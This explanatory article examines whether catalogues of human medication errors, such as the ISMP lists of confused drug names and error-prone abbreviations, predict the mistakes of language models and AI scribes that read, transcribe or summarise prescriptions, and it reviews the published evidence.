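# Human medication errors as a guide to testing language models that read prescriptions

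## Prescriptions, error catalogues and where language models come in

A medication error is a preventable mistake in prescribing, copying, dispensing, giving or monitoring a medicine, whether or not it causes harm. Many are mistakes in reading or copying, such as confusing two drug names, missing a decimal point or carrying an old dose into a new record. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) cites an estimate that medication errors of all kinds cause 712 deaths a year in England and contribute to 1,708 more. Health workers in the United States have reported medication errors since the 1970s, and safety organisations have used these reports to compile error catalogues, which are published lists of error types and triggers.

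Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the work of reading prescriptions. They pull drug names and doses out of clinic notes, transcribe photographed prescriptions and draft the medication section of discharge summaries. Whether catalogues of human errors are a guide to the models' mistakes depends on why people made those errors, so it helps to start with a single prescription and the people who handle it.

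### One line and its parts

Suppose a doctor writes "metformin 500 mg PO BID x 30 days".

| Text | Part | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| metformin | drug name | the generic name of a diabetes medicine |
| 500 mg | strength, and here also the dose | 500 milligrams each time |
| PO | route | by mouth (Latin *per os*) |
| BID | frequency | twice a day (Latin *bis in die*) |
| x 30 days | duration | for thirty days |

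The amount, route, frequency and duration make up the directions for use, which pharmacists call the sig. *Learn to Read a Prescription*, a guide for patients, traces the word to the Latin for "write" or "let it be labeled". Kendall Hunt's *Overview of Prescription Processing* uses the textbook terms inscription (the drug, strength and amount), subscription (the instructions to the pharmacist) and signa (the directions to the patient).

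A complete prescription contains more than this line. For a controlled substance in the United States, StatPearls (2026) lists the date, the patient's name, address and date of birth, the prescriber's details and signature, the dosage form, the quantity and the number of refills. A pharmacist can fill most gaps by phoning the prescriber, but not a missing patient name. It also helps to include the reason for treatment. If "diabetes" is written beside metformin, a reader is unlikely to mistake the drug for metronidazole, an antimicrobial with a similar name.

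Even a clearly written line needs interpreting. "500 mg" gives the dose, and the pharmacist has to work out how many tablets of the stocked strength that makes. "x 30 days" could mean that the patient should stop after a month or that the pharmacy should supply a month's worth. An experienced reader picks the second meaning because they know that patients usually take metformin for years, which the prescription doesn't state.

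Real directions are even messier. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) examined 25,000 prescriptions that US prescribers sent to one pharmacy chain on a single day in 2014. The direction in the metformin line, one tablet by mouth twice daily for a set time, appeared 479 times in 279 different wordings. "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily" had 832 different wordings. Reviewers found at least one problem likely to cause confusion or disrupt the pharmacy's work in 10.1% of the directions, most often a missing dose. One prescription for metronidazole tablets had the direction "5 mL, oral, three times daily". Another, for extended-release metformin, broke off at "Take 2 tablets in the am and take 2 tablets in". Copying either direction perfectly would still be unsafe, and the right response is to ask the prescriber.

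### From prescriber to patient

On its way to the patient the line passes through several hands:

1. The prescriber turns a decision into text, by typing, by handwriting or by choosing from a menu.
2. The prescription travels electronically, on paper or by phone. If it comes by phone, someone at the pharmacy writes down what they hear.
3. A pharmacy technician reads the line and enters it into the pharmacy's system, often rewriting "PO BID" as "by mouth twice daily". This is copying and interpreting at once.
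4. A pharmacist compares the entry with the original and judges whether the order makes sense.
5. Staff match the entry to a product on the shelf, count out the tablets and attach the label.
6. The patient, or a nurse in hospital, reads the label and acts on it.
7. At the next clinic visit, admission or discharge, another clinician copies the medicine into a new list, and that list may become the source for the next prescription.

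The definition of medication error widely used in the US covers this whole route and the monitoring that follows. It comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), which fifteen organisations and agencies formed in 1995 (Gallagher and Melnyk, 2020, *25 Years of Building Medication Safety*).

Electronic prescribing removed handwriting from the third step but left most of the retyping. BMJ's *Electronic transmission of outpatient prescriptions still requires significant pharmacist oversight* (2020) describes a study by Zheng and colleagues of nearly 530,000 prescriptions at a US mail-order pharmacy. Staff there edited 83.8% of the directions. In a sample of 966, about half arrived with a quality problem. Editing fixed 79.5% of the problems, although staff missed some and introduced others. English pharmacists seem to intervene less. In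 *The effect of the electronic transmission of prescriptions on dispensing errors* (2014), Franklin, Reynolds and colleagues found that pharmacists improved the labels on about one item in seven, whether or not the prescription was electronic.

Text can also be lost at this step. Health IT Answers' *Prescribing Clarity Isn't Optional* retells a case in which the directions read "Take 5 Tablet By Mouth As Directed – See Instructions" and the actual regimen was in a separate notes field. The pharmacy software did not capture that field, the technician missed it, and the patient received the wrong instructions. Technicians can catch errors as well as introduce them when they retype directions, so a language model that takes over the job has to catch at least as many errors as they do and introduce no more.

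### How a mistake gets into a catalogue

The best-known catalogues come from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit organisation that runs a voluntary reporting programme. Anyone who makes or notices an error can report it. According to ISMP's 2019 description of the process, a nurse or pharmacy technician logs the report and removes identifying details, and then all the professional staff review it. ISMP passes every report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the manufacturer. A team then decides which reports to investigate and publish in ISMP's newsletters. The team gives the most weight to whether somebody could take a specific action to prevent a repeat, and also considers novelty, harm and unusual contributing factors.

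This work has produced two lists. The first (ISMP, 2024) is a table of abbreviations, symbols and dose notations that people have misread, with the intended meaning, the misreading and a safer alternative for each. A dagger marks the entries that matter mostly in handwriting. The second (ISMP, 2024) contains pairs of drug names that people have confused, such as metformin and metronidazole, drawn from ISMP newsletters and earlier FDA and ISMP lists of look-alike names. Unlike the first list, it does not show how each mix-up happened.

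An entry therefore appears on the lists only if somebody noticed the error and reported it, and ISMP's staff thought others could learn from it. This selection makes the lists excellent sources of realistic traps, but it also means that a rare mistake can appear beside a common one with nothing to distinguish them.

The NCC MERP taxonomy, released in 1999, supplies the vocabulary for sorting reports. It has eight categories: patient information, the event, the patient's outcome, the product, the personnel involved, the type of error, its causes, and contributing factors. It records the type of error, such as "wrong route", separately from the cause, such as confusion between two names.

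In practice, error records are weakest on causes. In *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy*, Brixey, Johnson and Zhang tried to code 71 FDA reports of user error with infusion pumps. They could code the human cause in only about half, all under the single label "performance deficit". *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* describes the same problem in order entry, which is closer to prescriptions than infusion pumps are. Its reviewers could assign a cause to only 403 (31%) of the order-entry errors they analysed.

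NCC MERP also has an index that grades errors by outcome. In NCC MERP (2022), category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that did not reach the patient, including near misses that staff caught. In C the error reached the patient without causing harm, and in D the patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm or intervention to prevent it. Category E is temporary harm that required intervention, F is harm that required hospitalisation, G is permanent harm, and H is an error that required intervention to sustain life. Category I is an error that may have contributed to a death. Raters apply the scale fairly consistently. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), users of a hospital error database graded 27 scenarios with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

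However, the index grades errors by their outcome, which depends heavily on luck. The same tenfold overdose is category B if a pharmacist spots it and category I if nobody does and the patient dies. A model's misreading in a laboratory test never reaches a patient, so anyone grading its seriousness has to judge the harm it could have done.

### Why the lists give no error rates

Calculating an error rate requires a count of errors and a count of the opportunities for error. Voluntary reports give an incomplete count of errors and no count of opportunities. NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates* therefore rejects using such rates to compare organisations, citing differences in reporting culture, definitions, patients and methods of detection. Voluntary reporting finds far fewer errors than active surveillance, and the errors it misses are not random. According to ISMP's *Why "Benchmarking"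 Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance*, staff are more likely to report an error if it was severe or came close to the patient, and some have stopped reporting because earlier reports changed nothing.

*Auditory Perception of Drug Names*, by Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, gives two figures that show the difference between a share of reports and an error rate. One in six reported medication errors in the United States involves names that look or sound alike, but that share would rise if people stopped reporting other kinds of error. Observers in community pharmacies found the wrong drug in 0.13% of prescriptions, which implies about 5.2 million wrong-drug errors a year at four billion prescriptions. ISMP receives about 1,000 reports a year, according to an undated article in *Drug Topics*. The two annual totals may belong to different years, but even if every report concerned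 a wrong drug, ISMP would hear of roughly one such error in five thousand.

### What language models are asked to do

Models are used mainly at two steps of the route. At the third, they do the technician's work, such as extracting the drug, dose, route and frequency into separate fields from a typed note, a scan or a phone photograph. At the seventh, they do the work of the clinician who brings records together. A model may build one medication list from several sources, condense a hospital stay into a discharge summary, or draft a visit note from a recorded conversation, in which case the drug names start as speech and have to be transcribed.

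Typed text reaches a model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words converted into numbers. A common word is often a single token, while a drug name may split into several, and the split varies between models. The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software selects one. So a model that copies "metformin" generates the name afresh, strongly influenced by the source text. If an early fragment is wrong, the most likely continuation may be the rest of a different, correctly spelled drug name.

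This way of producing text permits an error that pharmacy catalogues have little reason to emphasise. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as incorrect output that looks plausible and fits its context, and notes that it can put inaccurate details into clinical notes. For prescriptions, the stricter term "fabrication" is more useful. It covers anything in the output that the source does not support, even sound advice. If a model adds "with meals" to the metformin line, many pharmacists would approve, but the addition is a fabrication because the prescriber didn't write it. The opposite error, an omission, is something in the source that is missing from the output.

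Researchers usually score extraction by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of output items that are correct, so fabrications lower it. Recall is the share of true items that the model found, so omissions lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either one is low. If a note contains ten medicines and a model lists nine, eight of them correctly, precision is 8/9, or 0.89, recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.84.

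These scores count errors against a known total, which voluntary reports lack, but they weight every item equally, so a tenfold overdose lowers the score as much as a wrong duration. The score also depends on the unit counted. If a model gets four of the five parts of the metformin line right, it scores 80% by field and zero by complete prescription. The second score is more relevant to the patient, who takes the prescription as a whole.

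### When a human mistake predicts a model's mistake

A catalogue of human errors helps predict a model's errors only if the trigger or the cause carries over. The trigger is the feature of the text that sets off the error, such as an ambiguous abbreviation, and the cause is whatever goes wrong in the reader. For daggered entries on the notation list, the trigger is mostly the shape of handwritten letters, which is absent when a model receives typed text but present when it receives a photograph of a handwritten prescription. Human causes such as fatigue or interruption have no direct counterpart in software, but a model may still produce the same wrong dose for another reason.

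Each mechanism in the catalogue gets one of three verdicts. A mechanism *recurs* if the same trigger leads a model to the same wrong output. It *recurs in another form* if the model produces the same wrong output for a different reason. For example, a hurried clerk might overlook an order to stop a drug, while a model might list the drug as current because nobody gave it the page with that order. A mechanism is *untested* if there is no adequate evidence.

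"Adequate" is a hard standard to meet when errors are this rare. If n independent trials produce no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A tester would therefore need about 2,300 representative prescriptions in a row without a wrong drug to show that a model picks the wrong drug less often than the 0.13% that observers found in pharmacies.

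## Drug names that are mistaken for one another

Similar drug names contribute to about one in six of the medication errors that US staff report. ISMP's list of confused names, launched in 2008, has grown to about 528 pairs, according to MDedge. Pharmaceutical Press' *look alike sound alike drugs and medication errors* gives examples of confusion between two generic names (carbamazepine, for epilepsy, and carbimazole, for an overactive thyroid), two brand names (Losec and Lasix), and a brand name and a generic name (Malarone and mefloquine).

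### Why people confuse names

People read words in groups of letters, so two names that begin or end the same way are easy to mix up. Edit distance is a simple measure of how closely two names resemble each other. It is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, are both eleven letters long, begin with "hydr" and end with "zine". They differ only in the middle, where one has "oxy" and the other has "ala". Those fragments have no letters in common, so the edit distance is 3.

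Edit distance misses some of the pairs that people confuse. Metformin and metronidazole, for example, have an edit distance of 9. They share little except their first three letters, which may be all that a hurried reader takes in. Edit distance also ignores how the names sound and which drug the reader expects to see. When Lambert and colleagues compared ways of ranking similar names against experts' judgements, a weighted combination of several measures did slightly better than any single one.

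Expectation strongly affects which drug name people hear. The same researchers played 197 recorded drug names to pharmacists, doctors, nurses and lay people. They made the task hard on purpose by filtering the sound to resemble a telephone line and adding a background of twenty voices, and the 74 doctors repeated only 34% of the names correctly. Most of the doctors' errors were garbled versions of the right name, but in about one response in ten they named a different real drug. Where the researchers knew how often doctors prescribed both drugs, the name given was that of the more common drug in 91% of these swaps. Some of this imbalance was inevitable, because the researchers had included many rare names, and most possible substitutes for a rare drug are more common than it is. Even so, familiar names were consistently easier to recognise. A test that uses a confusable pair should therefore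 put the rarer name in the prescription.

Laboratory tests of this kind predict real mistakes to some extent. *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* (Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians tried to identify 77 drug names that were hard to see, hear or remember. They typed each name and also picked it from a menu. A name's error rate in these tests correlated with its error rate in a national US pharmacy chain at r = 0.50, so the tests account for about a quarter of the variation between names (r² = 0.25). That makes them useful for screening, but other factors must explain much of a name's risk in a pharmacy.

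### Picking the wrong line from a list

Electronic prescribing lets people confuse names without misreading any handwriting. In May 2024 a three-week-old baby, Sidra Aliabase, died after a doctor prescribed sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride. The doctor confirmed in court that they had chosen the wrong drug from a drop-down menu, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*

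The article also describes a national alert from November 2025 about staff who recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug. Penicillamine comes before penicillin in an alphabetical list, and on some allergy screens it is the only result for "penicill". A patient with this mistake in their record could receive penicillin and have a fatal reaction.

Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the error has probably moved from reading prescriptions to writing them. On paper, the prescriber usually wrote the right name and a nurse or pharmacist misread it, whereas now the prescriber is more likely to select the wrong one. At one London teaching hospital, wrong-drug errors were more common with electronic prescribing than with paper, although wrong doses and illegible orders were less common. National incident data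 can't show whether the total number of look-alike errors has changed, because NHS England's reporting systems have no category for them and Franklin estimates that staff report about one in a hundred prescribing errors.

A model that reads the finished order cannot detect a selection error from the drug name alone. If "sodium acid phosphate" was selected by mistake, the name is still spelled correctly, and a perfect extraction reproduces it. Only the dose, the reason for treatment or the rest of the record could show that something is wrong.

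Software can also make a selection error when it matches the text it has read to the nearest entry in a drug dictionary. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes tests in which a smartphone app suggested Relaxo, a muscle relaxant, for a handwritten line that said Rolac, a painkiller. The researcher using the app accepted the suggestion.

### Copying a typed name

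A language model receives typed text as tokens, so "hydroxyzine" and "hydralazine" may become quite different sequences even though the names look alike. The model could still confuse them, since two similar names may share some tokens.

A simple, direct test would be to take pairs of names from ISMP's list, put each name in otherwise identical notes, ask a model to extract the medicines, and count how often it returned the other name in the pair. No published study appears to have done this.

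The closest study, *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether several programs could tell if a drug name was misspelled. The researchers took 69,824 names from RxNorm, a standard US drug vocabulary, and created misspellings by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. On 2,000 of these names, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.721, compared with 0.855 for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. On 200 names from nursing-home records, GPT-4o did better than the smaller model on most measures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result is much of a guide to current models.

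The task also differs from extraction because it tested only whether each name, shown alone, was spelled correctly. Hydralazine typed in place of hydroxyzine would pass, because it is a correctly spelled drug name. The nursing-home records do contain realistic and hazardous misspellings, such as "Zorfan" for Zofran, an anti-sickness drug, and "levison" for Levsin. If a model copies "Zorfan" unchanged, a pharmacist still has to resolve the error, but a model that silently corrects it has to guess which drug the writer meant. With a less obvious misspelling, the model could choose the wrong drug from a confusable pair.

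### What models infer from a name's ending

Models use the parts of a word, although they don't process its visual shape. The World Health Organization standardises many of the fragments in generic names to indicate a drug's class. For example, "-cillin" marks penicillin-type antibiotics, and the names of many beta blockers end in "-olol". In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how far models rely on such fragments, which linguists call affixes.

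The researchers started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, each with an example drug. For nearly every affix they had three names: the real drug, such as ampicillin; a fictitious drug with an invented stem and the real affix, such as "dimicillin"; and a wholly invented word, such as "dimiglimto". They checked on Google that the fictitious drugs did not exist. They then gave ten models two tasks. In the first, the models chose the meaning of a name from four options, one of which was "non-existent drug". In the second, they answered a question such as whether the drug was effective for a particular condition, and another model judged whether the answer treated the drug as real.

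The ten models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were more likely to believe an invented drug name if it contained a real affix. They chose the matching drug class more often for names like "dimicillin" than for names like "dimiglimto". In the multiple-choice task, this effect was stronger in larger models. In the open questions, two models with medical training accepted names most readily, whether these were real drugs, fictitious drugs or meaningless words. Asking models to reason first made them more cautious, but it also made them reject a few more real drugs. The researchers checked three models for expressions of doubt and found none in between 66% and 98% of the answers that accepted an invented name.

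#### Separating the stem from the affix

Accepting a fictitious drug doesn't show how a model handles real ones. For that, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the affix or both in 653 real names and measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The probabilities in this example are made up:

| Condition | Stem | Affix | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | real | real | ampicillin | 0.90 |
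| NR | invented | real | dimicillin | 0.70 |
| RN | real | invented | ampiglimto | 0.20 |
| NN | invented | invented | dimiglimto | 0.10 |

The total signal is the gap between the real name and the wholly invented one, 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix score is the share of that gap that the affix produces without the real stem:

affix score = (NR − NN) / (RR − NN) = (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75

The stem score is calculated the same way, (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the holistic score, the part that appears only when the right stem and the right affix occur together. In this example the model has recognised a penicillin but shows little knowledge of ampicillin specifically. The researchers repeated the calculation with ten sets of invented parts for each drug and averaged the results.

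They classed a drug as "no signal" if its total signal was not reliably above 0.1. They assigned each remaining drug to the category with the highest score if that score led by at least 0.1, and classed the rest as mixed. They applied this method to three models of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards: OLMo 3, Qwen2.5 and Meditron3, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training.

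| Model and task | Whole name | Affix | No signal | Stem or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 115 | 120 | 384 | 34 |
| OLMo, open question | 172 | 80 | 334 | 67 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 157 | 206 | 250 | 40 |
| Qwen, open question | 187 | 110 | 258 | 98 |
| Meditron, multiple choice | 152 | 204 | 242 | 55 |
| Meditron, open question | 97 | 39 | 474 | 43 |

Ai2, which developed OLMo, reports in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that 51–59% of the drugs produced little drug-specific signal in OLMo and another 12–18% depended mainly on the affix. A "no signal" result can have different causes. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo chose the right definition for only about a fifth of its no-signal drugs, which suggests that it did not know most of them. Meditron had 474 no-signal drugs in the open questions because it accepted almost any string of letters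 as a drug, so real and invented names scored alike.

Ai2 also reports that OLMo relied more on the affix for drugs that were rarer in its training data. The correlation was modest in the multiple-choice task (−0.21) and not significant in the open questions. The way names were split into tokens did not explain the reliance on affixes.

#### Mixing up drugs that share an affix

OLMo made the errors most relevant to confused names on real drugs with high affix scores. Asked whether the antihistamine antazoline helps with allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo described it as a drug that constricts blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means that invented names with the same ending typically seemed more like real drugs to the model than antazoline did. For seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, OLMo gave the targets and trial results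 of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". It correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which both had high holistic scores. These four cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate the error but don't show how often it occurs.

The models rarely mentioned the shortcut when explaining their answers. Mo and colleagues asked each of the three models to explain its answers for 70 real drugs that depended on the affix. OLMo chose the right definition for 56 of them and mentioned the affix in three. To confirm that the affix influenced the answers, the researchers copied OLMo's internal activity while it processed a name like "dimicillin" into a run on a wholly invented name. This raised the probability of the answer that matched the affix. The effect was clearest when the copied activity came from the last part of the name in the model's early and middle layers.

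These tests measure what a model infers from a drug's name, not whether it copies the name correctly, since no model had to extract "antazoline" from a note. In a summary, a model could spell the name correctly but add a class or purpose that the prescriber didn't write and that belongs to a different drug. A check that compares only names would miss this error.

### Brand names in place of generic ones

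*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested the opposite situation, in which one drug has two very different names. Physicians replaced generic names with brand names in questions from two medical exam collections. The answers should have stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 1–10%, and by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the better open models of the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%.

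The larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so they had learned the names. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised exam questions. In one public training collection, they found overlapping text for 99% of the test questions in one exam set and 34% in the other. If a model has partly memorised a question, changing a drug name in it makes the memorised text less useful, so the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how the model would handle brand names in a new clinic note.

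The same group returned to the subject that November with cancer drugs, in *Reliability of large language model knowledge* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o matched names correctly 95–97% of the time, and models detected drug interactions equally well with either kind of name. The interaction result is only weakly reassuring, because accuracy was below 26% on questions with four options, about what guessing would achieve, which left little room for a difference to appear. No one seems to have published a rerun of the exam experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

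### Names that arrive as speech

Much of the human problem with similar drug names returns when an AI system works from speech. Some clinics use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note. Julia Scott, a hospital pharmacist and informatics officer, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that this is "almost back to the days of verbal orders", and gave the example of a scribe that transcribes penicillin as penicillamine. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains that such an error is hard to correct because the note is drafted from the transcript, so the wrong name carries over, and an audio recording offers no packaging to check it against.

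The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case, collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, in which an AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Patients were often the ones who noticed errors of this kind. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

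The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that most of the AI scribes approved by the province produced inaccurate notes when evaluators tested 20 vendors' products on two simulated consultations. Accounts of the errors differ. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) says that 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, while *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* says only that 12 recorded information incorrectly. Even if the first account is right, the drugs recorded may not have had names that sounded like the ones prescribed, and two conversations are far too few to estimate how often such errors happen.

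#### What speech recognition tests measure

Speech researchers usually report word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An overall rate can hide errors in drug names, because they make up few of the words in a consultation. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) therefore reports a separate rate for medical terms. On 543 recordings of accented English with real drug vocabulary, three configurations of general-purpose recognisers got 22–24% of all words wrong but 31–34% of medical terms. MedASR, a model trained on doctors' dictation, got 18.6% of the medical terms wrong. This scoring rightly treats writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" as a complete miss. However, the medical terms include diagnoses and symptoms as well as drugs. The recognisers were also small models running with simple settings, so commercial scribes may do better.

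Older and narrower results look much better. The model in *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (2017) recognised 98.2% of the drug names used in treatment. The scribe in the more recent *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used a camera as well as a microphone, and recorded 2,160 items from simulated medication histories with 98% accuracy. Its 46 errors included wrong drug names, and the researchers thought some errors might reflect products that looked alike. Neither result shows how accurate such systems are when a spoken drug name sounds like another.

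Some evidence suggests that near misses are common. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), between 68% and 79% of the substitutions in medical terms differed from the correct text by fewer than five characters. A language model that revised the transcripts fixed about two thirds of these. Many were probably harmless misspellings, but the category can also include wrong drugs, since hydroxyzine and hydralazine differ by fewer than five characters. *MedSpeak* (2026) describes a correction system that stores links between terms that sound alike or are related in meaning. It improved transcription of spoken medical exam questions, with gains of 0.5–0.7 percentage points over the next-best method in anatomy and virology, but those subjects don't specifically test drug names.

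None of these studies used pairs from ISMP's list or reported which drug replaced which. It would be useful to know whether common names tended to replace rare ones. Speech recognisers probably tend to make this error, as Lambert's listeners did, because they weigh the sound against how likely each word is.

### Verdicts on spelling, sound and drug class

When a model reads typed text, the visual trigger for confusing similarly spelled drug names is absent, and no study has measured how often a model extracts one such name as the other.

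People confuse spoken drug names that sound alike, and the same confusion put the wrong drug in the record in the Healthwatch case. This one case shows that the error happens, but its rate is unknown.

A person who misreads antazoline as naphazoline will expect it to constrict blood vessels. The language model OLMo also described antazoline this way, even when given the correct name, apparently because of the name's ending. The evidence for this kind of error comes from answers to medical questions, mostly by small models, and nobody has yet measured how often the error enters a medication list or a discharge summary.

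## Abbreviations, symbols and decimal points

A misread drug name gives the patient the wrong drug, while a misread abbreviation or decimal point usually gives the right drug in the wrong amount. If a doctor writes "4U" for four units of insulin and a nurse reads the U as a zero, the patient gets 40 units, ten times the intended dose.

ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations* (2024) contains dozens of such misreadings. ISMP last revised the list on April 17, 2024, according to *ISMP updates list of error-prone medical abbreviations* in Becker's Hospital Review. In early 2026 the list's web page still gave the 2024 edition as the one to cite.

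### How large the errors are

These are some of the main entries. ISMP supplies the misreadings, and the size of each error follows from arithmetic.

| Written | Meaning | Misread as | Resulting overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4U | 4 units | 40 or 44 units | 10 or 11 times |
| 1.0 mg | 1 mg | 10 mg | 10 times |
| .5 mg | 0.5 mg | 5 mg | 10 times |
| 10mg | 10 mg | 100 or 1,000 mg (the "m" taken for zeros) | 10 or 100 times |
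| µg | microgram | milligram | 1,000 times |
| ng | nanogram | milligram | 1,000,000 times |
| QD | daily | four times daily (QID) | 4 times |
| QOD | every other day | daily, or four times daily | 2 or 8 times |
| q6PM | every evening at 6 | every 6 hours | 4 times |
| TIW | three times a week | three times a day | 7 times |

A larger dosing error can be less dangerous because it is easier to notice. Someone who misread 50 µg of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as 50 mg would need a thousand 50-microgram tablets for a single dose and would probably stop to ask. Someone who misread one tablet a day as four might not, because four a day looks like an ordinary prescription.

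Other abbreviations cause errors of no fixed size. D/C can mean "discharge" or "discontinue". If a doctor writes "D/C" above a list of medicines to take after discharge, a reader may think the patient should stop them all. HS can mean "half-strength" or "at bedtime", so a reader could give a full-strength product at night when the prescriber wanted a weaker one.

ISMP (2024) revised its advice and told staff to write "QHS" or "qhs" for bedtime instead of "HS" or "nightly". The mixed-case form "Qhs" is still on the list of abbreviations to avoid because people have read it as "qhr" (every hour).

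### Errors of shape and errors of meaning

Some of these errors happen because the reader misreads or misses a character. A U can look like a zero, a decimal point can be too faint to notice, and the tail of a handwritten q can look like an i, which turns QD into QID. In other cases the reader sees every character correctly but chooses the wrong meaning. This happens with D/C, HS and OD. OD can mean "once daily" or "right eye", and ISMP has reports of people putting oral liquids into patients' eyes because of this. MS stands for morphine sulfate, but people have read it as magnesium sulfate. M can mean "million" or, as a Roman numeral, a thousand.

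Typed text should remove most errors of shape for language models, because "U" and "0" reach the model as different characters. Every ambiguity of meaning should remain, since a typed "D/C" is as ambiguous as a handwritten one.

Typing a prescription should prevent fewer misreadings by people than by language models. On ISMP's list, the dagger for handwriting problems appears beside QD and QOD but not beside U, µg, "1.0 mg" or ".5 mg". People can still overlook a decimal point on a screen or a printed label, while a model that receives the text directly doesn't have to read it from either.

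A model could still fail for a few entries. Some older documents display µ by setting the letter m in a font called Symbol, so converting such a file to plain text can turn µg into mg before the model receives it. Long numbers may also cause errors. People miscount the zeros in "1000000 units", which is why ISMP recommends commas. A model may misread the number for a different reason. Its software may split a long number into several tokens, and earlier research found that the way digits are grouped affects a model's arithmetic.

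Commas can also be ambiguous. ISMP recommends them only in the United States because some other countries use a comma as the decimal point. In those countries, "1,000" can mean one, so a correctly typed number can cause a thousandfold error.

### Expanding abbreviations

The evidence on ambiguous meanings comes mainly from two studies of older models. Altinok (2024), in *D-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, gave seven models 200 statements about breast cancer trials and asked whether the trial reports supported or contradicted each one. Thirty-one statements contained medical abbreviations. Google's Gemini Pro, the best model overall, got four of those wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got ten. After reading the models' explanations, Altinok concluded that all seven understood the abbreviations and that most of the mistakes came from reasoning about numbers.

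The conclusion that numbers were the harder part depends on the models' explanations, because the error rates alone don't show it. Gemini Pro was wrong on 13% of the statements with abbreviations, 17% of the 78 statements with numbers and 18% of all 200. When Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude got a numerical statement wrong, they had done no calculation. Gemini Pro, for instance, agreed that 10 patients out of 67 was more than a sixth, without working out that a sixth of 67 is about 11.

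The abbreviations may also have been easy. Altinok found them with ScispaCy's abbreviation detector, which looks for short forms defined in the text, as in "positron emission mammography (PEM)". Prescribers use abbreviations such as QD and HS without defining them.

Clinic notes are a more realistic test. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to tidy 1,618 notes typed by doctors at a neurology clinic. GPT-4 corrected the spelling, sorted the text under standard headings and expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. The expansions scored 4.74 out of 5 for quality, but GPT-4 helped grade its own work, since the score was a consensus between the model and a human expert.

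The researchers compared 20 of the notes with the originals in detail and found no loss of clinical content. Those notes would contain about 316 expansions. Even if every one was correct, the true error rate could be nearly 1%, or about one wrong expansion in every seven notes.

The study was also a weak test of ambiguity. Hier and colleagues use MS as an example of a dangerous abbreviation because it can mean multiple sclerosis, mental status or morphine sulfate. But most of the patients had multiple sclerosis, and the prompt gave "MS -> multiple sclerosis" as an example of how to resolve a term, so a model that always chose multiple sclerosis would have done well.

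The researchers acknowledge that models cannot resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear or incomplete. A pharmacist can phone the prescriber in such cases. GPT-4 was instructed to expand abbreviations but was given no way to mark one as unclear, which encourages guessing. It was also instructed to keep common abbreviations in brackets after the full words, so a later reader could at least see what the doctor had typed.

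Neither study separately tested the entries on ISMP's list, such as "D/C" above a list of medicines with nothing nearby to show whether it means "discharge" or "discontinue". People make errors when that context is missing, and there seem to be no published results on how any model from 2025 or 2026 handles such cases.

### Tenfold errors without a misread decimal point

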